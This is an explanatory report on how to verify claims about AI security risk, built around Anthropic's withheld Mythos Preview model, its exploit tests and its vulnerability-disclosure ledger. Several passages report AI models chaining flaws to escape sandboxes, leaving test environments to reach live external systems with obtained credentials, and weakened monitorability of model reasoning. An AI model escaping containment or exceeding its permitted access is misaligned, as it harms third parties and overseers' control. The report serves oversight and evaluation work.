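# Verifying Claims about AI Security Risks: Disclosure, Independent Testing and Audits

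## Claims about AI security risks and what it takes to check them

AI security risk is the risk that someone uses an AI system for an attack, that someone attacks or steals the system, or that the system takes harmful actions on computer systems. The companies that train AI models (developers), security firms, governments and critics all make strong claims about how large this risk is. Much of the evidence behind those claims is private, sometimes for good reason. Verifying a claim means checking it with evidence that does not rest only on the word of whoever made it. This can be difficult even when a company publishes a great deal, as an April 2026 announcement by the developer Anthropic shows.

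### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and declined to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A companion post with the technical details, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to look overnight for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had working attack code the next morning.

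A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to do something unauthorized. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit, so a count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many break-ins are possible. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to turn into an exploit. In the FreeBSD operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of a server running a common file-sharing service. In the core of Linux, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it failed to exploit any of them remotely. It did combine two, three or four flaws at a time into exploits that turn an ordinary user of a machine into its administrator.

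Anthropic's most prominent findings were zero-days, flaws previously unknown to the software's developers. Zero-days are a good test of a model because it cannot have memorized them from its training data, but they are poor public evidence because publishing one before it is fixed reveals it to attackers. Anthropic followed coordinated disclosure, which means telling maintainers privately and publishing only after they have had time to fix the flaw. On launch day, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched and therefore secret.

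Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their claims were hard to verify. They described a few repaired flaws in full and published short digital fingerprints of some secret documents, so that readers could later check the documents against them. They also demonstrated the model on N-days, flaws that are public and patched but still open on machines whose owners have not updated them. From a list of 100 known Linux flaws, the model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for them succeeded. Anyone can study those flaws, but the model might have read about them in training. The researchers doubted that it was drawing on such knowledge because its exploits for unknown flaws were just as sophisticated, but readers could not see most of those exploits.

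A publicly disclosed flaw usually gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The FreeBSD flaw, for instance, is CVE-2026-4747. CVEs appear slowly, and some fixes never get one. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, relayed the company's count for May 22: 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers, 97 patched, and 88 of those with a CVE or an equivalent notice on the code-hosting site GitHub. By November, Anthropic's public ledger of fingerprints had grown to 37,966 findings, of which about a fifth were public and 217 had a recorded fix, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

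Anthropic said it held the model back because others would soon have similar ones and defenders needed a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days. In June, it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it moved existing members into a program with three tiers of access for vetted security professionals.

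Anthropic noted that its safety framework had not required the restriction, in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards that it published with the model. The framework is the company's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. An outsider who wanted to know whether the restriction was warranted therefore had no published threshold to test it against, only Anthropic's account of what the model could do.

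OpenAI had set a precedent in February 2019, when it announced the text generator GPT-2 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, and admitted that some researchers could reproduce it anyway. MIT Technology Review noted that the version published that month was 8% of the full size. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and its six-month follow-up made the last stage depend on what its partners found and whether anyone misused the 774-million-parameter version. It released the full model nine months after the announcement. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse yet but said it could not be aware of all threats, so it remained unclear whether the original fear had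 been wrong or the slow release had prevented misuse. Some of the same people then addressed the general problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which argued that published ethics principles were not enough. It compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, norms and institutions rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety. The paper proposed ten mechanisms to give AI something similar, including third-party audits, simulated attacks to find a system's weaknesses, rewards for reporting flaws, shared records of incidents, and secure hardware.

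### Four kinds of claim

Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one precise enough to be false, so that evidence and arguments can make it more or less likely. They also borrowed a scheme from safety engineering that separates the claim, the evidence, and the argument that links them. In AI security, the argument is often the weak part, because the claim goes beyond what the evidence supports, even when the evidence is sound. The kind of argument needed depends on the subject of the claim, and people regularly confuse four subjects: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, what attackers already do with AI, and how a company behaves internally.

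A claim about what a model can do needs a test on tasks of known difficulty, with a record of how many attempts the model had, which tools it used, how much human help it got, and what defenses it faced. The best evidence is a result that others can rerun. Flaws in how a program handles memory are easy to check, because a standard tool detects the faulty memory access automatically and exposes a false report at once. Carlini and colleagues focused on such flaws partly for that reason, and acknowledged that this near-perfect check does not work for errors of logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in. A success shows that a task is possible under the conditions of the test. A failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have got the best out of the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), third parties have reportedly drawn greater hacking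 ability from some models than pre-release tests had measured, by giving the models better supporting software.

Safeguards are the training and filters that should stop a model from helping an attacker. Pogorelec reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that the company called its safeguards as strong as those of the previous model. Both statements may be true, but the first is not evidence for the second. The number of blocked requests depends heavily on how often the filters stop harmless work, while the strength of the safeguards depends on how often a determined attacker gets through. Measuring that strength requires skilled people to try to get past the safeguards, and a record of how long they had and what access they were given.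 Even then, the result becomes less reliable over time because attackers keep learning.

Claims about what attackers already do with AI need evidence from real attacks and a baseline for what attackers would do without it. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. This figure doesn't measure what AI has added, because most of those attacks relied on existing methods, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, and an attacker who uses AI for part of the work might well have attacked without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that incident reports in general rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. Laboratory tests can't supply the missing evidence, because they show what attackers could do with a model if they had it, and in April 2026 almost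 no attackers had Mythos Preview.

Outsiders have the least evidence for checking a company's claims about its own conduct. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had held a 24-hour review of the model's behavior before giving its staff wide access on February 24. Only internal records and the people involved can confirm that the review took place, or how thorough it was. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that, by the company's own account, the most worrying behavior emerged only later, in monitored use.

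Companies can also be sincerely wrong about their own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had run several models with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated, and that the models had obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Later that month, according to its *Security* news page, Anthropic reported three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems.

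The Hugging Face case also shows why it matters to keep the kinds of claim separate. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, treats the case as a failure of containment, because the operators had not reliably enforced any boundaries. On that reading, the useful evidence is a description of the test environment and its controls. Readers who mistake the case for one about how capable the models were may ask for another benchmark score, which would not help them assess the containment.

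### Who makes the claims, and what they gain

Developers gain attention, customers and political influence from a model that sounds formidable. The security writer Schneier, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the April announcement a PR play that worked. Anthropic also drew a policy conclusion from it, that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), from 80,000 Hours, a group that campaigns on AI risk, countered that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by keeping the model off the market, which would be an expensive way to advertise. Both points have some merit. But the likely direction of error depends on the kind of claim, and developers may also understate danger. A company that wants to release a model has reason to rate its risks low and its safeguards high, and one that has just had an accident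 has reason to call the damage small.

Fear of attacks helps security vendors sell their products. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American in *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that vendors and corporate security chiefs have a rational incentive to stress severe consequences even if they privately expect much milder ones. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, added that organizations rarely suffer commercially for predicting disaster. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell defenses, were also launch partners of Project Glasswing. But vendors can also profit from playing down AI risks. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has published a running series on Anthropic's shortfalls.

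Officials are in a similar position to Swire's security chiefs. They lose little if a warning comes to nothing, but could lose their jobs if they stay silent before a serious attack. A government that wants its domestic AI industry to grow has a motive to play down the risks. In either case, the government may hold classified evidence that nobody else can examine. Campaigners on AI risk need the public to be worried. Skeptics build a reputation on not being fooled, and can do so with little effort. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus made a reasonable bet that the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic said, but admitted to not having had the chance to try it, so the bet adds no evidence.

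If we know what someone gains from a claim, we can judge in which direction any error is likely to lie and how strong the evidence should be, but we cannot tell from that alone whether the claim is false.

### Four questions to ask of the evidence

It helps to ask who produced a piece of evidence, who could check it, what they left out, and what comparison it rests on. In one result from April, for example, Carlini and colleagues had two models try to write working exploits for flaws that Mozilla had since patched in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

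Anthropic's own staff ran that experiment, so it is first-party evidence, meaning evidence from the party making the claim. Third-party evidence comes from a person or organization outside the company that built the model. Much evidence falls between the two. Outside security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, but Anthropic hired them and published the figure. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was more independent. It ran its own tests, in which the model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, but it also relied on Anthropic for early access.

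On April 7, a reader could look up the Firefox flaws but could not run Mythos Preview on them. Glasswing partners and the government testers could try the model themselves. Their access allowed a real check, but by far fewer people than publication would have.

Critics complained most about what the system card left out. According to flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, the card had no count of zero-days, no list of CVEs and no false-positive rate. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* made the narrower point that agreement on severity does not show how often the model flags sound code. Six weeks later, in the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that reviewers, mostly from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, and 1,094 as high or critical. That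 is a low rate of false alarms, but agreement on severity was lower than April's 89%, since about three in ten of the real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them. April's sample was smaller, and the two may not be comparable.

The figures of two successes and 181 compare Anthropic's old model with its new one. They are good evidence of a jump between the two, but they do not show how Mythos Preview compares with a skilled person, with other developers' models, or with what attackers can already do using the tools they have. The last of these comparisons is the one that matters for a decision about release, and it can show a smaller difference. Carlini and colleagues mention that an independent company had already got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw with human guidance. Mythos Preview did it alone, which matters a great deal for cost and scale, but the attack was already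 possible. A success rate also depends on the defences being tested. Martin likened the UK institute's result to a forward scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, and the institute itself acknowledged that its tests lacked many of the protections found on real networks.

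## What developers publish about their own models

People checking a claim about a model usually start with what its developer has published. Anthropic publishes a safety framework, system cards and risk reports. In the risk reports, two so far in 2026, it assesses the danger from all its models together.

### Frameworks, cards and risk reports

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. In each, a model can reach a High or a Critical threshold. Under version 2 (2025), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place during development as well as at release, according to *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을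 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also has thresholds, but since its third version (February 2026) it has put more weight on an overall judgment of risk. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in four areas: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, automated research, and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). None of these covers people using the model to break into computers, so the policy did not require Anthropic to hold the model back.

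The Mythos Preview card is about 245 pages long and covers training, the release decision, policy-related tests, hacking, alignment, the model's possible welfare and its general abilities. Hacking takes up seven pages, although the separate technical post adds much more. Anthropic gave hacking twice as much space in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. That card also reports which requests the safeguards block and how well they resist attack.

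A developer's system card can include unfavorable findings about its own model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has nearly 30 pages on an overseer's ability to tell what the model is doing by reading its written reasoning, and that ability had become substantially worse, as InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) noted. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separated the tests that informed its decision on the Critical cybersecurity rating from "additional informational assessments", so outsiders can see which results the rating depends on. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons, but rated only the larger one, Astra, High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

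Risk reports can cover models that have no system card. Anthropic's August 2026 report revealed "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### From a test result to a statement about risk

Anthropic's staff test several snapshots of a model from different points in its training, and for some tests they use a version without safeguards. Subject experts write up the results, and colleagues comment on them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decides what the results mean for the conclusions of the latest risk report, without using a formula to turn the scores into a level of risk.

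OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 also went beyond the test results. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits, InfoQ reported. OpenAI then gave it the company's first Critical rating for cybersecurity. The threshold for that rating covers many hardened systems, so OpenAI had to generalize from the programs it had tested. It chose the stricter rating, which brings extra obligations. That gives the decision some credibility, although security customers can also take a Critical rating as a sign that the model is very good.

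At Anthropic, the tests have become less useful for such decisions because the models get nearly everything right. Mythos Preview solved all 35 exercises that the company ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, in all ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 also got a perfect score, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the card's hacking results. Cybench scores therefore don't distinguish a model that Anthropic sold to the public from one it thought too dangerous to release. Anthropic acknowledged that it now relied more on trends in performance and on reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective". Those reports also needed checking. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed,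 or of a different kind.

Developers sometimes have to decide whether a score in a range they consider dangerous counts. On a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people. In April, it had conceded that on a very literal reading of its policy, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" toward novel weapons. It said that the policy was about a much larger kind of help, and that it would probably revise the wording. Both decisions may be right. But a threshold is a weak constraint if the company can reinterpret it after seeing the score, so outsiders should examine these decisions most closely. Some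 already do. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) accused the company of gaslighting its readers about automated research.

Developers can also change their risk ratings because of events outside their planned tests. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The September card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking tests, rather than to a measured rise in bad behavior.

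Anthropic's April statement that catastrophic risks remained low did not address whether the model would make ordinary break-ins more common. The company's policy is about catastrophes such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. For legal purposes, the company uses a lower threshold, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Ransomware that shuts down a few small companies would fall far below either threshold.

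### The browser exploit test

Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6 in the Firefox experiment, and the result led to a useful argument about how to read a system card. Critics pointed out that Mythos Preview fully succeeded in about 72% of its attempts, mostly through two bugs that Mozilla had already fixed, but in only 4.4% once Anthropic removed those bugs. Both figures are correct, but they support different claims.

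Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and ran five attempts from each group, 250 in all. The model attacked the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, inside a test program. The program lacked Firefox's sandbox, which normally keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer. To succeed fully, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which JavaScript alone can't do. A controlled crash counted as partial success.

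The card shows the results in bar charts, and *Section 3* gives the values. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72.4% of attempts, and at least partly in 84.0%. These figures match the technical post, in which Carlini and colleagues counted 181 working exploits and 29 further cases of partial control. Out of 250 attempts, 181 is 72.4%, and the combined total of 210 is 84%. Opus 4.6 fully succeeded in 0.8% of attempts, or two out of 250, according to *Firefox 147*, a companion summary.

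Anthropic noticed that nearly every successful attempt used the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes the model had started from. It removed the crashes those bugs caused and ran the test again. The full success rate fell to 4.4%, or 11 attempts if there were again 250. The combined rate of full and partial success hardly changed, at 85.2%.

The 72.4% success rate is good evidence that when a list of known crashes includes a very promising one, Mythos Preview will usually pick it out and finish the exploit, while the previous model almost never will. This skill matters because an attacker needs only one good bug. But the figure does not mean that the model can exploit 72% of browser flaws, or that it wrote 181 different attacks. The 250 attempts were also not separate problems. If they had been, the usual 95% confidence interval would be about 67% to 78%, and the second run's result was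 far outside that range after Anthropic removed just two bugs.

The 4.4% is good evidence that Mythos Preview struggled to get from a crash to full control without the two most convenient bugs, but it doesn't rule out a real improvement over Opus 4.6. Without those bugs, Opus 4.6's rate of full or partial success fell from 15.2% to 7.6%, while Mythos Preview's held steady. Anthropic counted four bugs that Mythos Preview could use to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. The research group Epoch AI also found a large increase in the ability to exploit flaws, using a wider set of hacking benchmarks.

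Mozilla had fixed every bug in the test by the next version, Firefox 148, and Anthropic built the test afterwards, so it makes little difference that the two bugs were already fixed. The fixes would matter if the model had read about them in training, and the success rates alone can't rule that out.

Without the two bugs, the score of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose from 4.4% to 12.0%. (This 4.4% includes partial successes and is a different figure from the one the critics cited.) After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet had recognized the two promising bugs and wasted its attempts on them, and that it explored more widely without them. If so, the choice of bugs can change a model's score considerably even when its skill stays the same.

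The test had no sandbox, so neither figure shows that Mythos Preview could take over the computer of someone who visits a malicious page in Firefox. Carlini and colleagues reported a separate exploit in which the model chained four flaws and escaped the sandboxes of a browser they did not name. The critics could make their case about the Firefox test only because Anthropic had run and published the second version.

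### How outsiders grade disclosure

Several groups score how much developers disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has 100 indicators worth one point each. They cover what goes into a model (data, labor, computing power), the model itself (including its abilities, risks and safeguards), and how people use it after release. The researchers gather public information, invite the companies to add to it, and score the result. The average score was 37 in October 2023, rose to 58 in May 2024 and fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. The largest American developers were in the middle. The researchers changed the indicators and the list of companies for 2025, which may explain some of the fall.

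Most of those points have little to do with attacks. A company can earn many of them by describing its data and suppliers, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that outsiders know more about its models' hacking abilities than about Mythos Preview's.

*STREAM* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, which is closer to what a reader of the Firefox test needs. It was developed with advice from 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers which threat a test represents, how the testers built and graded it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, how people or other models did on the same tasks, and what the developer concluded. The first version is for chemical and biological tests, so anyone who applies it to hacking has to adapt it. The Firefox test would do fairly well against the standard,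 because Anthropic reported the number of attempts, the grading scheme, the model's settings and the missing defenses, though it gave no human baseline.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. Outside experts assess risk testing, safety frameworks, governance and other matters, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep far more capable AI under control. The grades depend on both what a company does and what the experts think it should do, so a low grade may reflect a disagreement about policy as much as a gap in the evidence.

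None of these schemes can verify what a company publishes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has about 100 pages on the risks from its models and the measures against them. But from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons were not running on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed. When it disclosed the gap in August, it also retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. Under a checklist, the February report would have earned credit for describing the filters, whether or not they were running.

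Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) alongside Mythos Preview on April 7. Three days later, it clarified a passage about red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The testers had attacked only one key component of the system that monitors the model. Readers who took the original wording at face value would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

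A report can also leave out its worst findings, and readers can't tell from the text. Mowshowitz, in a review of the August report titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much alarming information Anthropic had volunteered, but only assuming it was not silently omitting anything worse.

### What developers withhold

Anthropic said in its 2025 pilot risk report that it had removed text that would directly help people misuse its models or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. One appendix in its February 2026 report contains only the words "Appendix redacted". The company shows some of the missing text to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version with five passages that the public one lacks.

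Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test, because later models may train on them and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. For this reason, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends keeping a large part of any test set private. It also recommends withholding methods for getting past safeguards and test questions that amount to instructions for a cyberattack. In their place, it asks evaluators to publish information such as how they built and validated the test, a general description of its contents, and perhaps some made-up examples. It also asks them to state the uncertainty in their results and any conflict of interest.

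Critics of the April announcement wanted error rates and the number of attempts behind each success, among other things. Such figures give an attacker very little, and Anthropic has since published some of them. In May it reported how many of the model's findings reviewers had confirmed, without having to reveal any flaws. At launch, Carlini and colleagues had already given the number of attempts and the cost for some searches. They ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of less than $20,000. The search turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Someone who saw only the $50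 figure would think the search was hundreds of times cheaper than it was.

Developers have stronger reasons to keep some figures secret than others. Attackers might use the rate at which others get past a particular model's safeguards to choose which model to try, and a detailed breakdown of costs could help a competitor. Neither concern applies to how often a bug-finding model raises a false alarm, or to how many attempts it took to get a benchmark score.

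A total is also of little use unless the developer states what it covers. After Claude models had reached real systems from test environments, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked in a follow-up letter which period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. If most of the runs had no possible route to the internet, the rate at which models take such a route when they have one could be much higher than three in 141,006. The office also asked for the prompts and for what the models' reasoning showed. These may be harder to release safely, but Anthropic could state how many of the runs had a route to the internet without publishing them.

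## Vulnerability reports and sealed records that outsiders can check later

Coordinated disclosure keeps the details of a flaw secret only for a time. When the finder publishes the full report, readers can't tell whether the finder wrote it months earlier or after reading the patch, unless the finder published evidence of the report when it was written. The fingerprints that Anthropic published in April, called hash commitments, provide this kind of evidence.

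### How Anthropic seals a finding

A hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length string called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and a file that differs by one letter gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can work back from the digest to the file, so attackers learn nothing useful from it. Nobody can find two files with the same digest either, so the developer can't later swap the report for a better one.

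In their April post, Carlini and colleagues published 15 digests of hidden reports and attack code for flaws in browsers, Linux, cryptography libraries, a smartphone's lock screen and other targets. The researchers promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger that does the same thing in a standard format.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each record is a document in JSON, a plain-text format in which every item has a label. The record gives the project, the exact version of the code, the location of the bug, a description, steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a digest of the attack code. One extra space would change the record's digest, so Anthropic sorts the labels, removes the spaces between items and uses a standard character encoding. The record is then canonical, meaning there is only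 one correct way to write it.

Anthropic runs the record through the hash function SHA-3-512 and lists the digest on the ledger. Until the company reports the flaw to the maintainer, the public sees only the digest and a date. After that, the ledger also shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic reveals the project and the type of bug, and posts the JSON document. A reader can then download the document, run SHA-3-512 on it and compare the result with the digest on the ledger.

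If the record's digest matches the one published earlier, nobody has altered the record since then. A match doesn't prove that the contents are accurate, and Carlini and colleagues pointed out that a hidden file could even be empty. To confirm the flaw, somebody has to get the right version of the software, follow the steps in the record and see whether the program fails as described.

A match also can't show what a developer left out. Someone who seals ten different predictions and opens only the correct one will appear to have known the answer. Anthropic's ledger gives some protection against this, because the company says it never removes a digest, even when it withdraws the finding. It may withdraw a finding because the finding was wrong or repeated a known issue, or because an edit to the record produced a new digest. If it does so before the reveal, the public sees only a crossed-out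 digest and a date, and never learns the reason. Readers can count these entries, and a large share of them would be grounds for suspicion, but readers couldn't tell from the count how many findings were false. They also can't use the ledger to detect findings that Anthropic never entered.

The ledger is weakest on dates. According to the Anthropic dashboard that hosts it, the "Date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the digest or first listed it. Outsiders must also take Anthropic's word for the discovery date. In May the company made a stronger commitment, stating that it published each digest "immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated the finding. That statement survives in ThreatCluster's *Disclosure ledger*, an aggregator's copy of the page, but is no longer on the current page.

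Copies that Anthropic doesn't control can supply the missing dates. If a web archive saved the ledger on June 1 with a digest on it, the record existed by June 1, regardless of the date column, though it may be much older. Coopersmith did something similar for the May totals by quoting them on a public mailing list, which keeps its own dated archive. Anthropic also publishes a digest of all the data behind each version of the dashboard. Anyone who saves that digest can later tell whether the company has changed a figure in that version.

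Old copies can also reveal changes. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* linked a flaw in the publishing software Ghost to one of Anthropic's finding numbers. The November dashboard lists the security advisory for that flaw under a different number. Anthropic may have merged two duplicates or replaced the record, but its list of advisories doesn't indicate any change.

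### The counts of November 2, 2026

Anthropic's dashboard also shows how many findings have reached each stage between discovery and repair. The May figures below come from a saved copy of the dashboard and from Coopersmith's message.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
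| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model produced, before anyone sorted the results. Anthropic reports 37,966 candidates, but the ledger has only 7,349 entries, so at least four out of five candidates have no public digest. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that these candidates exist.

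Anthropic's 94.2% "true positive rate" is the share of reviewed findings that reviewers confirmed as real flaws, which statisticians call precision. Outside firms reviewed only 17% of the 37,966 candidates, confirming 6,009 and rejecting 367. The share of all candidates that are real would be 15.8% if the 31,590 unreviewed ones were all false, and 99.0% if they were all real. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but the dashboard can't show where.

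The 94.2% rate may not hold for all the candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe and the firms therefore did not review a random sample. The dashboard compares severity ratings for 1,868 of the reviewed findings, and the model had rated 77% of them high or critical. Applying the rate to every candidate would give nearly 36,000 real flaws, but that estimate could be too high or too low. Findings that look severe may be easier to confirm than the rest, because a dramatic crash is hard to dispute. Or the model may be wrong more often when it rates a finding as severe, in which case the rate could be higher among the unreviewed candidates. A random sample would settle this with fairly little work. If the firms reviewed 400 of the remaining candidates, chosen at random, they could estimate the rate for all the candidates to within about five percentage points,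 with 95% confidence.

The severity ratings have a similar problem. The firms agreed exactly with the model on 88% of the 1,868 findings, but on only 170 of the 302 (56%) that it had rated critical. They moved most of the others down to high. The comparison also covers only findings on the ledger, which are those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. If the company tends not to report findings that a firm has downgraded, the model's ratings will look more accurate than they are. In the November comparison, only 4% of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical turned out to be less serious, compared with about 30% in May. The model may have improved, but the choice of findings probably explains much of the difference.

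The "true positive" figure also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker could reach the faulty code. Anthropic engaged all six of the outside firms and acknowledges that they can make mistakes.

The November update lowered three totals from the month before: all reports to maintainers, direct reports, and reports that maintainers had acknowledged. Anthropic had found that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, so it marked them on the ledger and stopped counting them. It also stopped counting some it had withdrawn. Anthropic deserves credit for announcing the correction, but outsiders could hardly have caught the error, because two sealed records of the same bug have different digests and look like two bugs. The note doesn't mention the 37,966 candidates, which may also contain duplicates.

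Anthropic sent 63% of its reports directly to maintainers, without the outside firms' check. According to the dashboard, these reports may include false positives. In May, the dashboard listed maintainers' requests as the reason for sending reports directly, but it now lists them as only one of the reasons. In their April post, Carlini and colleagues had promised that Anthropic would announce any loosening of human review in advance. The change in wording doesn't prove that Anthropic broke this promise, since its own staff may have reviewed the direct reports, but it is a good reason to ask who reviewed them.

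### Replies, patches and catalogue entries

Maintainers know their own code and don't work for Anthropic, so their reactions are a more independent check than the firms' reviews. By November 2, they had acknowledged 3,635 reports, or 71%. An acknowledgment usually comes before the other signs. It is also the weakest evidence, because Anthropic counts any response, including one in which the maintainer says the report is wrong.

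A patch is much better evidence because a maintainer has judged the problem worth changing the code for, and anyone can read the change if the software is open source. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure than the true positive rate. But a patch doesn't always show that Anthropic's report was needed. Garrity found several patches on the ledger that seemed to be older than Anthropic's reports, and noted that another company, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

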